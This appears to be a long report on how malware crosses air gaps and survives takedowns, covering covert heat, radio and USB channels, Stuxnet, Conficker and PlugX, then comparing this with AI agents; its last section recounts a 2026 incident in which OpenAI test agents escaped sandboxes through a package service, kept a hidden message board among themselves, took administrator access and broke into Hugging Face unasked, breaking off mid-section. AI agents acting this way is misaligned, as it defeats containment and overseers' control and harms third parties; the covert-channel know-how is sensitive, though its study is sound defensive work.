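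Distance alone cannot produce that pattern. Signal strength cannot explain it either, because the signal was stronger at eight metres than at nine. Guri suggests reflections and hardware variation as causes. Short test messages may be another, because nearly all the non-zero error rates equal 1/24, 2/24 or 3/24, as they would if each message were about 24 bits long. An error rate of 100 per cent presumably means the message never arrived, since random guessing would get half the bits right. Slower transmission plausibly holds up better at a distance, but the individual percentages deserve little weight.

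The watch received the signal best when it had a clear line to the computer. Guri estimates that the wearer's torso, if it is in the way, may weaken the signal by more than 30 decibels, leaving less than a thousandth of its power. Typing on a nearby keyboard interfered very little because most of the noise from typing is at lower pitches than the signal.

*SPECTER* describes malware that signals by changing the power or operating state of a device plugged into a USB socket, without hiding anything in the data that passes through the socket. Somebody outside reads the changes. Choi and colleagues tried this on a Windows laptop and a desktop running Ubuntu Linux, and both could signal through a charging phone. An app on an Android phone decoded the bits, but with an iPhone a person had to watch the charging symbol. At 0.2 bits per second, a 256-bit key takes over 21 minutes to send.

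Of the five other accessories tested, a mouse, a webcam and a USB hub worked on the Windows laptop, a keyboard and a headset adapter did not, and none worked on the Ubuntu desktop. The mouse was the fastest, at 1 bit per second, but its light went out and it stopped responding whenever the malware disabled it.

In the radio version, the antenna touched the mouse's cable. Two messages, of 6 and 48 bits, came through correctly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that two examples don't establish an error rate. They did not test the antenna at greater distances or in noisier surroundings, and nobody yet knows how errors in this channel grow with distance or noise.

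### Radio commands from outside

An inbound channel lets an attacker send new orders to software that would otherwise have to follow the plan it arrived with. Staat and colleagues found that ordinary circuit boards can pick up radio signals even though they weren't designed to. All 14 boards they tested, including cryptocurrency wallets and a small drone, responded to radio. One board received a test message at 1,000 bits per second. At three metres every bit was correct, and at 20 metres 781 of 12,565 bits (6.2 per cent) were wrong. If those errors were random, the channel could still carry about 660 bits of actual message per second by Millen's formula. Transmission also succeeded from five metres away through a concrete wall.

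The 20-metre result used a transmitter of about 20 watts. A transmitter about 400 times weaker reached one metre, with an error rate of 7.9 per cent. Rates of up to 100,000 bits per second also appear in the paper's abstract, but the test at that speed showed only that the pattern of bits remained recognisable and did not count errors.

The devices were bare circuit boards, out of their casings. Staat and colleagues replaced each locked chip in the wallets with an identical unlocked one so that they could run their own software. This is a fair way to study the physics, but it leaves out the work of breaking into a locked device.

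### Countermeasures and their costs

When Staat and colleagues tested their main defences, a metal enclosure effectively ended reception, and even aluminium foil around a plastic case counted as one. Adding a continuous metal layer to a circuit board cut the number of sensitive paths from 87 to 53, which helps but isn't enough. They also point out that a device that passes conventional emission tests may still let signals in, because those tests check what it gives off.

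Foil does little to block low-frequency magnetic fields. *ODINI* recommends special magnetic alloys, but rooms lined with them are expensive, weigh several tons, and shield poorly against the lowest frequencies. Equipment that drowns out or cancels the field is also expensive. Running random work on the processor would blur the signal for less money, but it slows the computer, and capable malware could switch it off. Software that looks for suspicious processor use would raise many false alarms, because many legitimate programs load the processor in bursts.

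The most thorough defense against ultrasound that *SmartAttack* describes is to remove or disable speakers and microphones. This does not eliminate all acoustic channels, though Guri writes that it does. *PowerHammer* describes two earlier ones, both from Guri's own group, that use the noise of a cooling fan and of a hard disk's moving arm. Banning smartwatches is simple in principle but hard to enforce. Ultrasonic monitors raise false alarms because motion sensors and industrial machines also emit ultrasound. Jamming may disturb medical or industrial sensors.

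For USB, Choi and colleagues suggest logging every time the computer enables or disables a device, restricting unused sockets and keeping personal phones away from sensitive machines, but they tested none of these measures. A list of approved devices would not help by itself, since an approved mouse can carry the signal. Malware with administrator rights may also be able to tamper with the log. The Register's *Air gaps* reports that one security researcher's clients filled their USB sockets with glue.

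Distance works against a wider range of these channels than any other defence, and its main drawback is the floor space it takes up. Half a metre between computers would stop the heat channel, according to *BitWhisper*'s measurements. The magnetic channel requires a larger gap, especially if the receiver is more sensitive. Distance protects least against inbound radio because the attacker can use a stronger transmitter, so shielding matters more there. Cutting the power stops the malware on the isolated machine from using any of the channels in the table, but the receiver's owner keeps any data it has already picked up.

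### Whether it would work in a guarded building

John-Paul Power of the security company Symantec told The Register that such attacks are often impractical because they depend on too many variables. Latter, a security specialist quoted in the same article, still favours plain physical security, even though Latter's method worked outside a laboratory. Latter gives the example of a person playing one audible tone per second for 20 minutes in an office cubicle, which a colleague at the next desk would surely notice.

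The sceptics' best evidence is a review by the security company ESET (2021) of the 17 publicly known sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks. All of them moved data on USB drives, and ESET found no known or suspected use of a covert physical channel. It advises defenders to block the methods attackers are known to use before addressing theoretical ones.

In 2013, the researcher Dragos Ruiu described one alleged counterexample, malware nicknamed BadBIOS that supposedly communicated between computers through speakers and microphones. According to SideChannel's *USB based malware raises suspicions of hostile attacks in air gapped environments*, Ruiu never shared evidence that would have let antivirus companies catalogue it. Two German researchers later showed that the method could work, but not that anybody had used it.

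Researchers who build these channels acknowledge that some are of limited practical use. Mimran, speaking about the Ben-Gurion University project behind *BitWhisper*, told Dark Reading that heat was unlikely to be much use for stealing large amounts of data. *BeatCoin* (2018), a study of stealing keys from isolated cryptocurrency wallets, rates heat as less relevant even for a single key. It also considers channels that need special receivers less feasible for that kind of theft. *ODINI*, which relies on a hidden magnetic sensor, is among the less feasible designs by that standard.

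The researchers reply that a little data can be enough. Yisroel Mirsky, a co-author of *BitWhisper*, told Scientific American that about five bits would be enough for a simple command, such as an order to start destroying data. At eight bits an hour, that takes less than 40 minutes. Mirsky also explained why an attacker who can bring in a USB drive might still use heat. The channel gives the attacker control later, without anyone having to sit at the computer. Staat and colleagues make a similar point about radio. Using another USB drive requires another physical visit, tampering with supplies usually works only once, and defenders may close either route after an alarm.

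ESET acknowledges that its count may also miss cases, because security companies find new malware largely through reports from their products, and computers on air-gapped networks send none. A radio or heat signal leaves less evidence for investigators than a USB drive does, so the known cases probably underrepresent covert channels. The lack of known covert-channel attacks is therefore weaker evidence that none have happened, but it doesn't show that any have. USB drives are easier to use and have been shown to work, so the sceptics are probably right that most attackers would use them first.

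A laboratory experiment can show that a channel exists, because one working example is enough, just as a single counterexample is enough to show interference in Goguen and Meseguer's sense. An operator who claims that no data can cross an air gap is therefore wrong about at least some common equipment. Whether a channel would go unnoticed for long enough depends on the staff, the layout of the room and what the defenders monitor, and none of the five studies in the table tested its channel against guards or a monitoring team. The *SPECTER* malware would have to switch the mouse off and on repeatedly for more than four minutes to send one 256-bit key. Choi and colleagues accept that where such effects are noticeable, the attacker needs an opportunity, such as an unattended computer.

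## Recorded intrusions: how malware has reached isolated networks

Outside the laboratory, malware has usually crossed air gaps on a USB drive that somebody plugged in, often an employee or contractor with an ordinary reason to be at the machine. The two best-known cases are Agent.btz, which got into classified US military networks, and Stuxnet, which damaged an Iranian nuclear plant.

### Agent.btz

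In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed signals from a hidden program that was trying to contact its controller from inside the military's network for secret material. The program, Agent.btz, had been circulating on the internet for months and had also reached a network for top-secret intelligence. The NSA could not tell how long it had been there. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reconstructs the case from interviews with two dozen officials and others.

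Accounts of how the malware arrived agree that it came on a USB drive but differ on the place and the motive. Lynn (2010), then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a drive, which someone then inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Lynn also explained that the person was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one (Garamone, 2010, *Lynn*). Nakashima's sources thought it likely that a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan had used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many infected, but never identified the one that introduced the malware.

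Some of the officers who cleaned up the networks doubted that spies were responsible. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) notes that Agent.btz was a variant of an older worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn told Shachtman that the code was tied to a foreign intelligence service, but agreed that it wasn't the most capable threat. If the officers were right, the case is more worrying for users of air gaps, because common malware would have reached secret networks without anyone aiming it at them.

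The networks' isolation may still have limited the harm. Agent.btz needed outside instructions to select and send files, and Shachtman describes the classified networks as barely connected to the public internet. The officials Nakashima cites knew of no evidence that the program had reached its controller or delivered any secret documents, but one officer told Shachtman it was unclear whether anything had got out.

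The program relied on receiving instructions, so NSA staff designed a reply that made it shut itself down. They had built and tested the reply within about a day of briefing senior officials. But the military still had to take infected computers offline one by one, clean them and reformat their disks. According to Shachtman, the effort took nearly 14 months. Poor records made the work harder. The head of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later.

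### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was built for sabotage by altering the instructions in industrial controllers, most likely those that ran the uranium centrifuges at Natanz. The earliest sample in Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* dates from June 2009, and a security company first reported the worm on 17 June 2010, so it spread for about a year before anyone publicly identified it. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes an older version that spread inside engineering project files, which people shared or carried on removable drives.

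Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through, which let analysts trace its path backwards. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten starting points at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified four of the organisations as companies working in industrial automation. The fifth was probably the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges. Companies like these have reasons to exchange files with a plant or send people to it.

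Kaspersky points out that the first infection came only hours after the worm's file was built, which almost rules out a USB drive as the way it reached the suppliers. In a scenario it labelled as speculation, Symantec suggested that a contractor or insider then brought the worm into the plant, and that a removable drive carried it to the unconnected computers that program the controllers.

Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, instead report, based on intelligence sources, that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence entered Natanz posing as a mechanic. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, the recruit either used a USB drive directly or infected the system of an engineer at the plant. Both accounts could be true, each of a different version of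 Stuxnet, since Zetter and Modderkolk date the attack's effects from 2007 and Symantec's ten starting points date from 2009 and 2010. In either case, someone the plant had reason to admit probably brought the code in.

Stuxnet's developers expected the target computers to have no internet access, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. Unlike Agent.btz, which was of little use without its controller, Stuxnet could carry out the sabotage without outside instructions, so checking that the plant was still offline would not have stopped it.

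Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) says that every infection traced through the worm's log began outside the plant, contradicting early reports that Stuxnet had escaped from Natanz. The worm spread from one supplier to another company's network, probably that of Iran's largest steelmaker, and then to thousands more systems. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran.

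Symantec counted infections by monitoring the worm's attempts to contact its controllers. On 22 August 2010, it noticed that no new infections were being reported from Iran. It thought this was most likely because Iran had blocked those outgoing connections, not because the worm had stopped spreading. The block would have stopped the attackers from sending orders to the infected machines, but it would also have hidden those machines from outside observers and left them infected.

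Nobody outside Iran has established how long it took to remove Stuxnet. According to the Jerusalem Post, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems in some centrifuges, but said the problems were solved. In February 2012, European and US officials told Reuters that Iranian engineers had purged the worm from the country's nuclear equipment, according to Dawn's *Experts say Iran has neutralized Stuxnet virus*. Fox News' *Experts agree Iran likely disabled crippling Stuxnet computer virus* adds that secrecy made the date hard to determine. Counting from the first public report of the worm, removal could have taken between five and 20 months.

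### Seventeen toolkits

In 2021, ESET compared 17 malware frameworks, including Agent.btz and Stuxnet. A framework is one or more programs built to pass information secretly between an isolated system and an attacker. The 17 span about 15 years, and four became known in the first half of 2020. All were designed for some form of espionage, and at least one was also designed for sabotage. They all attacked Windows computers. ESET attributes every one to the kind of skilled, persistent group that usually works for a government.

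Most of the frameworks let the attacker work remotely. The attacker first infects an internet-connected computer in the organisation, often by email, and the malware copies itself to USB drives plugged into that computer. An employee who uses one of these drives on the isolated network unknowingly carries the code across. In rarer cases, ESET found no connected computer involved, and all the evidence pointed to an on-site accomplice who prepared the drive and collected the results.

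Once the drive was in the isolated computer, some frameworks exploited a flaw in Windows that ran their code automatically. Others relied on a user to open a disguised document or installer, or on the accomplice to start the code. More than three-quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcuts or Windows' automatic-start feature, either to get in or to spread further.

About half of the frameworks could only send data out. They arrived with a list of tasks, usually to survey the system and steal files, that the attacker could not change afterwards. The rest could also receive commands, but most of them supported only a few.

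Data on a USB drive takes time to arrive, but an employee who carries a full 64-gigabyte drive across once a day moves an average of nearly 6 million bits per second. That is almost 6,000 times the fastest rate reported for the laboratory channel that uses a computer's memory as a radio transmitter. An attacker who can use a drive therefore has little reason to prefer radio for large amounts of data.

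### Later cases

ESET described another espionage group, GoldenJackal, in 2024. The group attacked isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and it repeatedly targeted a national government body in a European Union country from May 2022 to March 2024. It built a separate set of tools for each campaign. ESET's report was the first public description of the embassy tools, five years after their first known use.

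According to ESET's reconstruction of the embassy attack, malware on a connected computer copied itself to any USB drive inserted there. On the isolated computer, a user probably opened what looked like an ordinary folder on the drive, and the malware then saved a description of that computer to the drive. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the malware sent the description to the attackers and received new programs to carry back on the drive. The isolated computer would then run these programs without anyone opening a file.

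Parts of this account are inference. ESET never saw the component that first spread to the drive or the one that must have copied stolen files from the isolated computer, and it could not trace how the attackers got into the connected computer. The evidence that the main tool could deliver programs by USB drive is stronger, because ESET had the tool's code.

In the most recent example, the security company Zscaler found a campaign by the North Korean-backed group APT37 in December 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes one tool that relays commands and stolen data on removable media, and another that replaces a user's files on a drive with shortcuts that start the malware. An earlier stage downloads its programs from a commercial cloud-storage service, which is an indirect path wherever the network filter permits that service. Park names no isolated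 network that the attackers reached, so the report is evidence that they built these tools but not that the tools got into an isolated network.

### Heat, sound, light and radio in the record

None of these cases relied on a computer's own heat, sound, light or radio emissions to cross the gap, and the BadBIOS allegation is still unproven. The evidence for radio is better when an attacker can plant hardware. A leaked NSA catalogue lists a USB device with a hidden radio transmitter and receiver, made for two-way contact with software on an isolated computer. The entry shows that an intelligence agency had such equipment, but it does not document a particular intrusion.

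The public record is biased because it omits intrusions that were kept secret as well as those that were never detected. The Pentagon kept details of the Agent.btz breach classified until Lynn's article appeared almost two years later, and other governments may never have disclosed breaches of their own.

Three of ESET's 17 frameworks help check, in part, for bias from missed detections. They are known only from leaked CIA documents, which describe them as operating between 2013 and 2016, and ESET has never found a sample in use. Their inclusion on the list therefore didn't depend on investigators detecting them, yet they too used USB drives. Three tools from one agency are a small sample, and another leak, the NSA catalogue, did reveal radio equipment. Still, the three frameworks make it less likely that USB drives dominate the record only because they are easier to detect.

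### What still has to cross

People have to bring data, software updates and repairs to an isolated system, and attackers have exploited this. Agent.btz probably crossed while somebody was moving data, and Stuxnet came through companies that did industrial work. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) also lists configuration mistakes, such as a wrongly set firewall, as a way into isolated networks.

Isolated computers are hard to update safely. Over ten years, Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts, a type of file that many of the frameworks exploited. An isolated computer gets those fixes only if somebody brings them in, so its owner must either leave known flaws open or use the same kind of route that attackers use. Checking each delivery on a separate machine first reduces the risk, but it won't catch malware that the checker doesn't recognise.

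A complete ban on USB drives is hard to sustain. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* reported that the Pentagon banned them worldwide in November 2008, even though troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used them constantly. According to Nakashima, officers objected because they relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The military partly lifted the ban in February 2010, once it had other protections in place.

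Those protections were meant to stop malware, but a person with legitimate access can also take data out. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. Guri also cites Edward Snowden, who reportedly copied NSA files onto portable storage in 2013.

Guri mentions data diodes, protective links whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A diode pointing inwards can deliver updates to an isolated AI system without letting it reply through that link. But the operator presumably wants the system's results, and those need a second route. An agent might put code on a drive, or in any file that staff later take outside. That code would run elsewhere only if someone opened an infected file or the receiving computer had an unpatched flaw. Limiting the results to plain text of a fixed length and opening them on a machine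 that cannot run programs from the drive would remove much of that risk.

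## Recorded outbreaks: malware that continued after its origin was disabled

Malware that has already spread is hard to stop at its source. When police or security companies disable the servers behind an outbreak, some programs keep copying themselves without orders, and others sit idle until someone new takes control of them. Operators who are still free may build a new network. An intruder may also have left a backdoor that can keep working after the machine's owner fixes the original flaw.

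### Worms that spread without orders

Conficker appeared in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives one estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker was a worm, and a later version also spread on USB drives. The infected computers formed a botnet, a group of machines that one controller can command together.

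Each infected computer looked for orders at 250 web addresses a day, which it generated with a formula. The worm's author could send orders by registering any one of them, so the defenders had to block all 250. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the bodies that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to block them. They reconstructed the formula, registered the addresses in advance and pointed them at a sinkhole, a server that records incoming connections and sends no orders. The author then released a version that tried 50,000 addresses a day, and nearly a million computers received it despite the group's efforts. The group blocked most of those addresses too. Members told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was preventing the author from controlling the infected computers and their biggest failure was not cleaning them.

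*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measures the outbreak in 62 countries from the sinkhole's records. The number of infected machines kept growing until about the end of 2010, nearly two years after the records began, because the worm needed no orders to spread. It then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country. At that rate, an outbreak halves in about 18 months and shrinks to a hundredth of its peak in almost ten years. Six years after the defenders took over the addresses, nearly a million machines were still infected.

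Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had national programmes that helped internet providers warn customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster there. Some providers may have ignored the warnings because the worm no longer had a controller. Two North American providers that contacted their customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests that nobody maintained many of the remaining machines.

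Chinese espionage groups have used PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, since 2008. In 2020, one of these groups, Mustang Panda, added a component that copies PlugX to USB drives so that it can reach unconnected networks, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. It spreads much as GoldenJackal's malware did, disguised as an ordinary folder.

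By September 2023, the control server for one version of the PlugX worm had stopped responding. Researchers at the French security company Sekoia bought the server's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that 90,000 to 100,000 addresses connected to the server's address each day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months. These totals differ from the number of computers because several computers can share an address, and one computer can appear under many addresses as its provider changes them. Asghari and colleagues found that German addresses typically changed every 24 hours, so the six-month total probably overstates the outbreak far more than the daily figure does.

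PlugX did not verify the source of its commands, so Sekoia could send it a command to delete itself. The Conficker Working Group could not do this, because Conficker accepted only updates digitally signed by its creator. Sekoia developed two ways to remove PlugX. The simpler one removed it from a computer with a single reply but did not clean infected USB drives. The more thorough one also cleaned any drive plugged in at the time, but it required rearranging files on someone else's drive. Sekoia left the decision to national authorities because of the legal risk of altering computers it didn't own.

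French prosecutors began a clean-up on 18 July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infections, 22 showed interest in removing them and ten went ahead, mostly using the simpler method. The campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 IP addresses, an average of more than ten each. Some addresses probably served several computers, and some computers may have been reinfected from a drive. Sekoia told The Hacker News (2024) that the number of addresses was small because the most infected countries had not asked for help and some participants had selected only certain networks.

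The American part of the operation ran from August 2024 to 3 January 2025 under nine court warrants. It removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The French and American totals count different things and may overlap, so their sum would be misleading. Both are much smaller than the 90,000 or more addresses that had been connecting each day. Deletion worked where a country authorised it and a computer was online to receive the deletion command. Other infections would last until antivirus software removed them or owners replaced their machines.

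### WannaCry's kill switch

In May 2017, one central action slowed the WannaCry worm across much of the world. The worm encrypted files on infected computers and demanded payment to unlock them. It reached more than 150 countries within hours, even though Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months earlier.

Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact one web address that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it stopped. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it, without knowing at first what this would do. After that, new copies on connected computers usually got an answer and shut down.

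The switch worked because the original copies all checked the same address, which was available for anyone to register. Hutchins also did not have to find the infected computers or persuade their owners to repair them, whereas the Conficker clean-up had been weak because it relied on owners' cooperation. The shutdown reply that NSA staff designed for Agent.btz used a similar weakness, since that program also acted on replies from outside.

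But the switch did not unlock files that WannaCry had already encrypted or close the flaw in Windows, and it had no effect on modified versions without the check. It also worked only if the infected computer could reach the internet.

### Infections that isolation sheltered

*Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) reports that WannaCry still spreads inside isolated industrial networks. A computer with no outside connection cannot reach the address that Hutchins registered, so its copy of the worm gets no answer and keeps spreading. Carhart and Hoff, who work for the industrial security company Dragos, conclude that an isolated network may be more exposed to the continued spread of WannaCry than a connected one. The owner can fix this problem by setting up a server inside the network that answers the worm's request.

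Conficker also survived on an isolated network after defenders took over its control addresses in 2009. On 24 April 2016, a routine security check at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany found the worm on a network connected with the equipment that moves fuel rods. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says that a USB drive most likely brought it in, and that the plant shut down for two days while staff wiped the infected systems and scanned the others. The network had no internet connection, which kept the worm from spreading outside or contacting anyone, but people at the site still had to find and remove it.

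Remote clean-ups cannot reach a disconnected machine. Paganini (2024), in *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*, quotes Sekoia's warning that infections on air-gapped networks were "beyond our reach". Sekoia was even more concerned about USB drives, which can stay infected for a long time in a drawer and bring the worm back when somebody plugs them in. Infection counts also miss isolated machines. Asghari and colleagues could not count computers behind firewalls that blocked outgoing connections to the sinkhole, and Symantec could no longer detect Stuxnet infections in Iran once the infected machines were unable to connect out.

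Old malware can be hard to remove even when the owner knows about it. Carhart and Hoff say that finding 10 to 70 different old infections in one industrial network is not unusual. Many of the computers are too old for current antivirus software, and some run machinery that cannot be stopped without notice. A contractor's laptop may also reinfect a network that staff have just cleaned. Carhart and Hoff therefore accept that it may sometimes be better to leave the malware in place for a while, and formally record the risk, than to rush a clean-up. In the meantime, the malware's traffic and memory use can make ageing equipment crash. Dragos sells this kind of work and mostly sees sites that have asked for help, so its experience is better evidence of how these infections persist than of how common they are.

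Disconnecting an infected computer is still a good first step. NCSC Ireland's *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report*, from the Irish government's cyber security centre, tells owners to do this immediately, then examine and scan the computer, change all passwords and, if doubts remain, reinstall the operating system. The later steps are needed because disconnecting the computer stops its network traffic but doesn't remove the infection.

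### Dormant infections that found a new controller

Sekoia bought control of a worm for $7, and an attacker could have done the same. SecurityWeek quotes the company's warning that anyone who owned the server, or could intercept its traffic, could send arbitrary commands to the infected computers. In a separate case, someone took over a set of old Andromeda malware infections to spy on the computers' owners.

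Andromeda, also called Gamarue, was a criminal botnet used mainly to install other malware. NCSC Ireland links it to 80 malware families and says security products detected or blocked it on more than a million machines in an average month. Police arrested its alleged operator, a Belarusian, in 2017. The arrest and accompanying takedown removed the people and servers that controlled the botnet, but copies of the malware remained on computers and USB drives. In 2021 it was found on refurbished laptops that a British government scheme had given to vulnerable children, according to Computer Weekly.

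In December 2021, an employee of a Ukrainian organisation plugged in a USB drive infected with Andromeda malware and clicked on a malicious link. According to Dark Reading's *Russia-Linked Turla APT Sneakily Co-Opts Ancient Andromeda USB Infections*, that version of Andromeda dated back to at least March 2013. The malware began contacting its old control addresses, some of which had expired. In January 2022, a new owner started using one of the expired addresses to collect information about the computers that contacted it. The security company Mandiant discovered the operation that September and reported it in January 2023, linking it to Turla, an espionage group based in Russia.

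The new controllers used only some of the infections they inherited. MITRE ATT&CK's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes how they delivered two further programs to selected earlier Andromeda victims in Ukraine. But Computer Weekly says Turla spread the infected drives itself. The dates fit MITRE's account better, because the drive infected the Ukrainian organisation the month before the old address came back into use. In either case, Turla gained access through malware that somebody else had written years earlier for a different purpose.

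More than four years passed between the arrest and the takeover. The infections were no threat to national security for most of that time, so it was easy to give them a low priority. Asghari and colleagues had warned against this reasoning in 2015, since a machine with one neglected infection is often open to others. Over six weeks, about 15 per cent of the addresses infected with a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's records, though the overlap was only 6 per cent when they compared the lists day by day.

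Defenders can prevent a takeover like Turla's by keeping the old addresses registered for as long as any infected machine might contact them. Registration costs little per address, but someone must keep paying after public interest in the outbreak fades. The only permanent remedy is to clean the infected computers and drives.

### Operators who rebuilt

Emotet's return in 2021 was due more to people than to leftover infections. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and became a service that installed other criminals' malware on computers it had infected, usually by email. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers, an operation that Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced on 27 January. They redirected the infected computers to police servers and sent them an update that made Emotet delete itself on 25 April.

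Within three months of the takeover, police had removed the program from most of the computers that were online to receive the update, without having to ask each owner to do anything. This clean-up was far more complete than those of Conficker and PlugX.

In mid-November 2021, researchers nevertheless saw another criminal botnet, TrickBot, installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. Emotet's operators therefore didn't need their old servers or the computers that police had cleaned. They still knew how to run the business, presumably had the program's source code, and had a partner with infected computers to share. Police in Ukraine had arrested two suspects in January, but evidently others who could restart Emotet were still free.

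The January action gave potential victims about ten months without Emotet. The rebuilt network then sent further waves of infected email, with breaks of several months, until it went quiet in the spring of 2023. It remains unclear why it stopped, and no police operation announced at the time explains it.

### Access that survived the repair

Patching a flaw does not remove intruders who have already used it. In May 2023, the American company Barracuda discovered that attackers had been exploiting a flaw in its email security gateways since at least October 2022. These appliances check an organisation's incoming mail for threats. Barracuda quickly patched the flaw, but the intruders had already installed their own programs on some of the appliances, and they altered those programs and added others while the company was responding.

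On 6 June, Barracuda told the owners of compromised appliances to replace them immediately, regardless of which patches they had installed. Mandiant, which investigated for Barracuda, found signs of compromise on about 5 per cent of the appliances and attributed the campaign to a group spying for China. In August, the FBI was still seeing active intrusions and called the patches ineffective.

Replacing the appliance was not always enough. Mandiant reported that the intruders had hidden a program in the saved settings of a few chosen victims, so an owner who copied those settings onto the new appliance could infect it too. Replacement worked only if the owner also checked what went onto the new machine and changed any passwords the intruders might have stolen from the old one.

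In April 2025, Fortinet, which makes firewalls and other security equipment, disclosed that an intruder had kept access to devices after their owners had patched the flaws that originally let the intruder in. A link left in the device's file system still allowed outsiders to read files, possibly including the device's settings, and ordinary updates had not removed the link. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for compromised machines, counted more than 16,000 affected devices that month. The French government's incident response team had handled related break-ins dating from early 2023, so the access may have lasted about two years in some cases.

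Owners of Fortinet devices could keep their hardware because the company knew exactly what the intruder had left behind and could write an update that found and deleted the link. They still had to assume that the intruder had read their settings, and to replace any credentials stored there. Barracuda faced intruders who kept changing what they installed, so it could not be confident that any update would remove everything.

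### Comparing malware with AI agents

None of these programs planned anything. Conficker checked for instructions at addresses that defenders could calculate in advance, and WannaCry stopped spreading whenever one web address answered. People made the decisions that kept Emotet going, and people changed the malware on Barracuda's appliances. A capable AI agent might do some of that work itself if it were running somewhere, for instance by noticing that a control address had stopped responding and choosing another. Defenders could then rely less on the fixed behavior that had made a kill switch or a sinkhole possible.

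Far fewer machines can run a large model than can run a worm. Conficker can survive for years on an office computer from 2003, using so little memory and processing power that the owner doesn't notice. The most capable models need many gigabytes of weights and expensive specialised chips, and the owners of machines that can run them have reason to investigate unexplained electricity use. Smaller models run on ordinary computers but are less able to plan. The million machines still infected with Conficker after six years are therefore weak evidence that a large model could spread and hide in the same way.

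These outbreaks are better evidence about the ordinary code that an agent might leave behind. A scheduled job or a hidden account needs no more computing power than a worm, and it behaves the same way whether a person or a model created it. Agents involved in incidents in 2026 left lasting effects outside their own machines. The remedies used against malware apply directly to such leftovers.

The famous outbreaks probably make cleanup look harder than it usually is. The malware's creators designed it to spread or resist removal, and researchers wrote about it because removal went badly. An agent that was only trying to finish a task may leave nothing worse than a clearly named job on a server that the agent's owner controls.

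In another respect, malware may be easier to remove than code left by an AI agent. Thousands of victims had nearly identical copies of PlugX, so two researchers could study one copy and write a deletion message that worked on all of them. An agent that can program could write different code for each machine it reaches, and a message that deleted one program would then leave the others running.

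## Incident reports from 2026: what AI agents left behind after being cut off

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet from sandboxes meant to keep them offline, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had asked them to. Between 5 and 20 July, the agents lost some or all of their access four times, and each time something they had made, stolen or learned remained.

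Most of the detail comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August alongside a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). All times are in UTC.

### A package service as the way out

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the tests without some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to find out the most the models could do. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it carried out most of the activity.

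The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch new packages, which gave agents an indirect path to the internet. Many agents shared it, so agents that were supposed to work alone could also leave things there for each other.

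Agents had discovered both uses two months earlier, during training. On 12 May one agent left a note on the service asking for a file that was missing from its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became what OpenAI calls a message board. On 26 May agents exploited a flaw to make the service send internet requests for them. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security incident did not know the board existed or how much it mattered. On 26 June agents obtained administrator access to the service and created accounts there. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop.

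### The shutdown of 5 July

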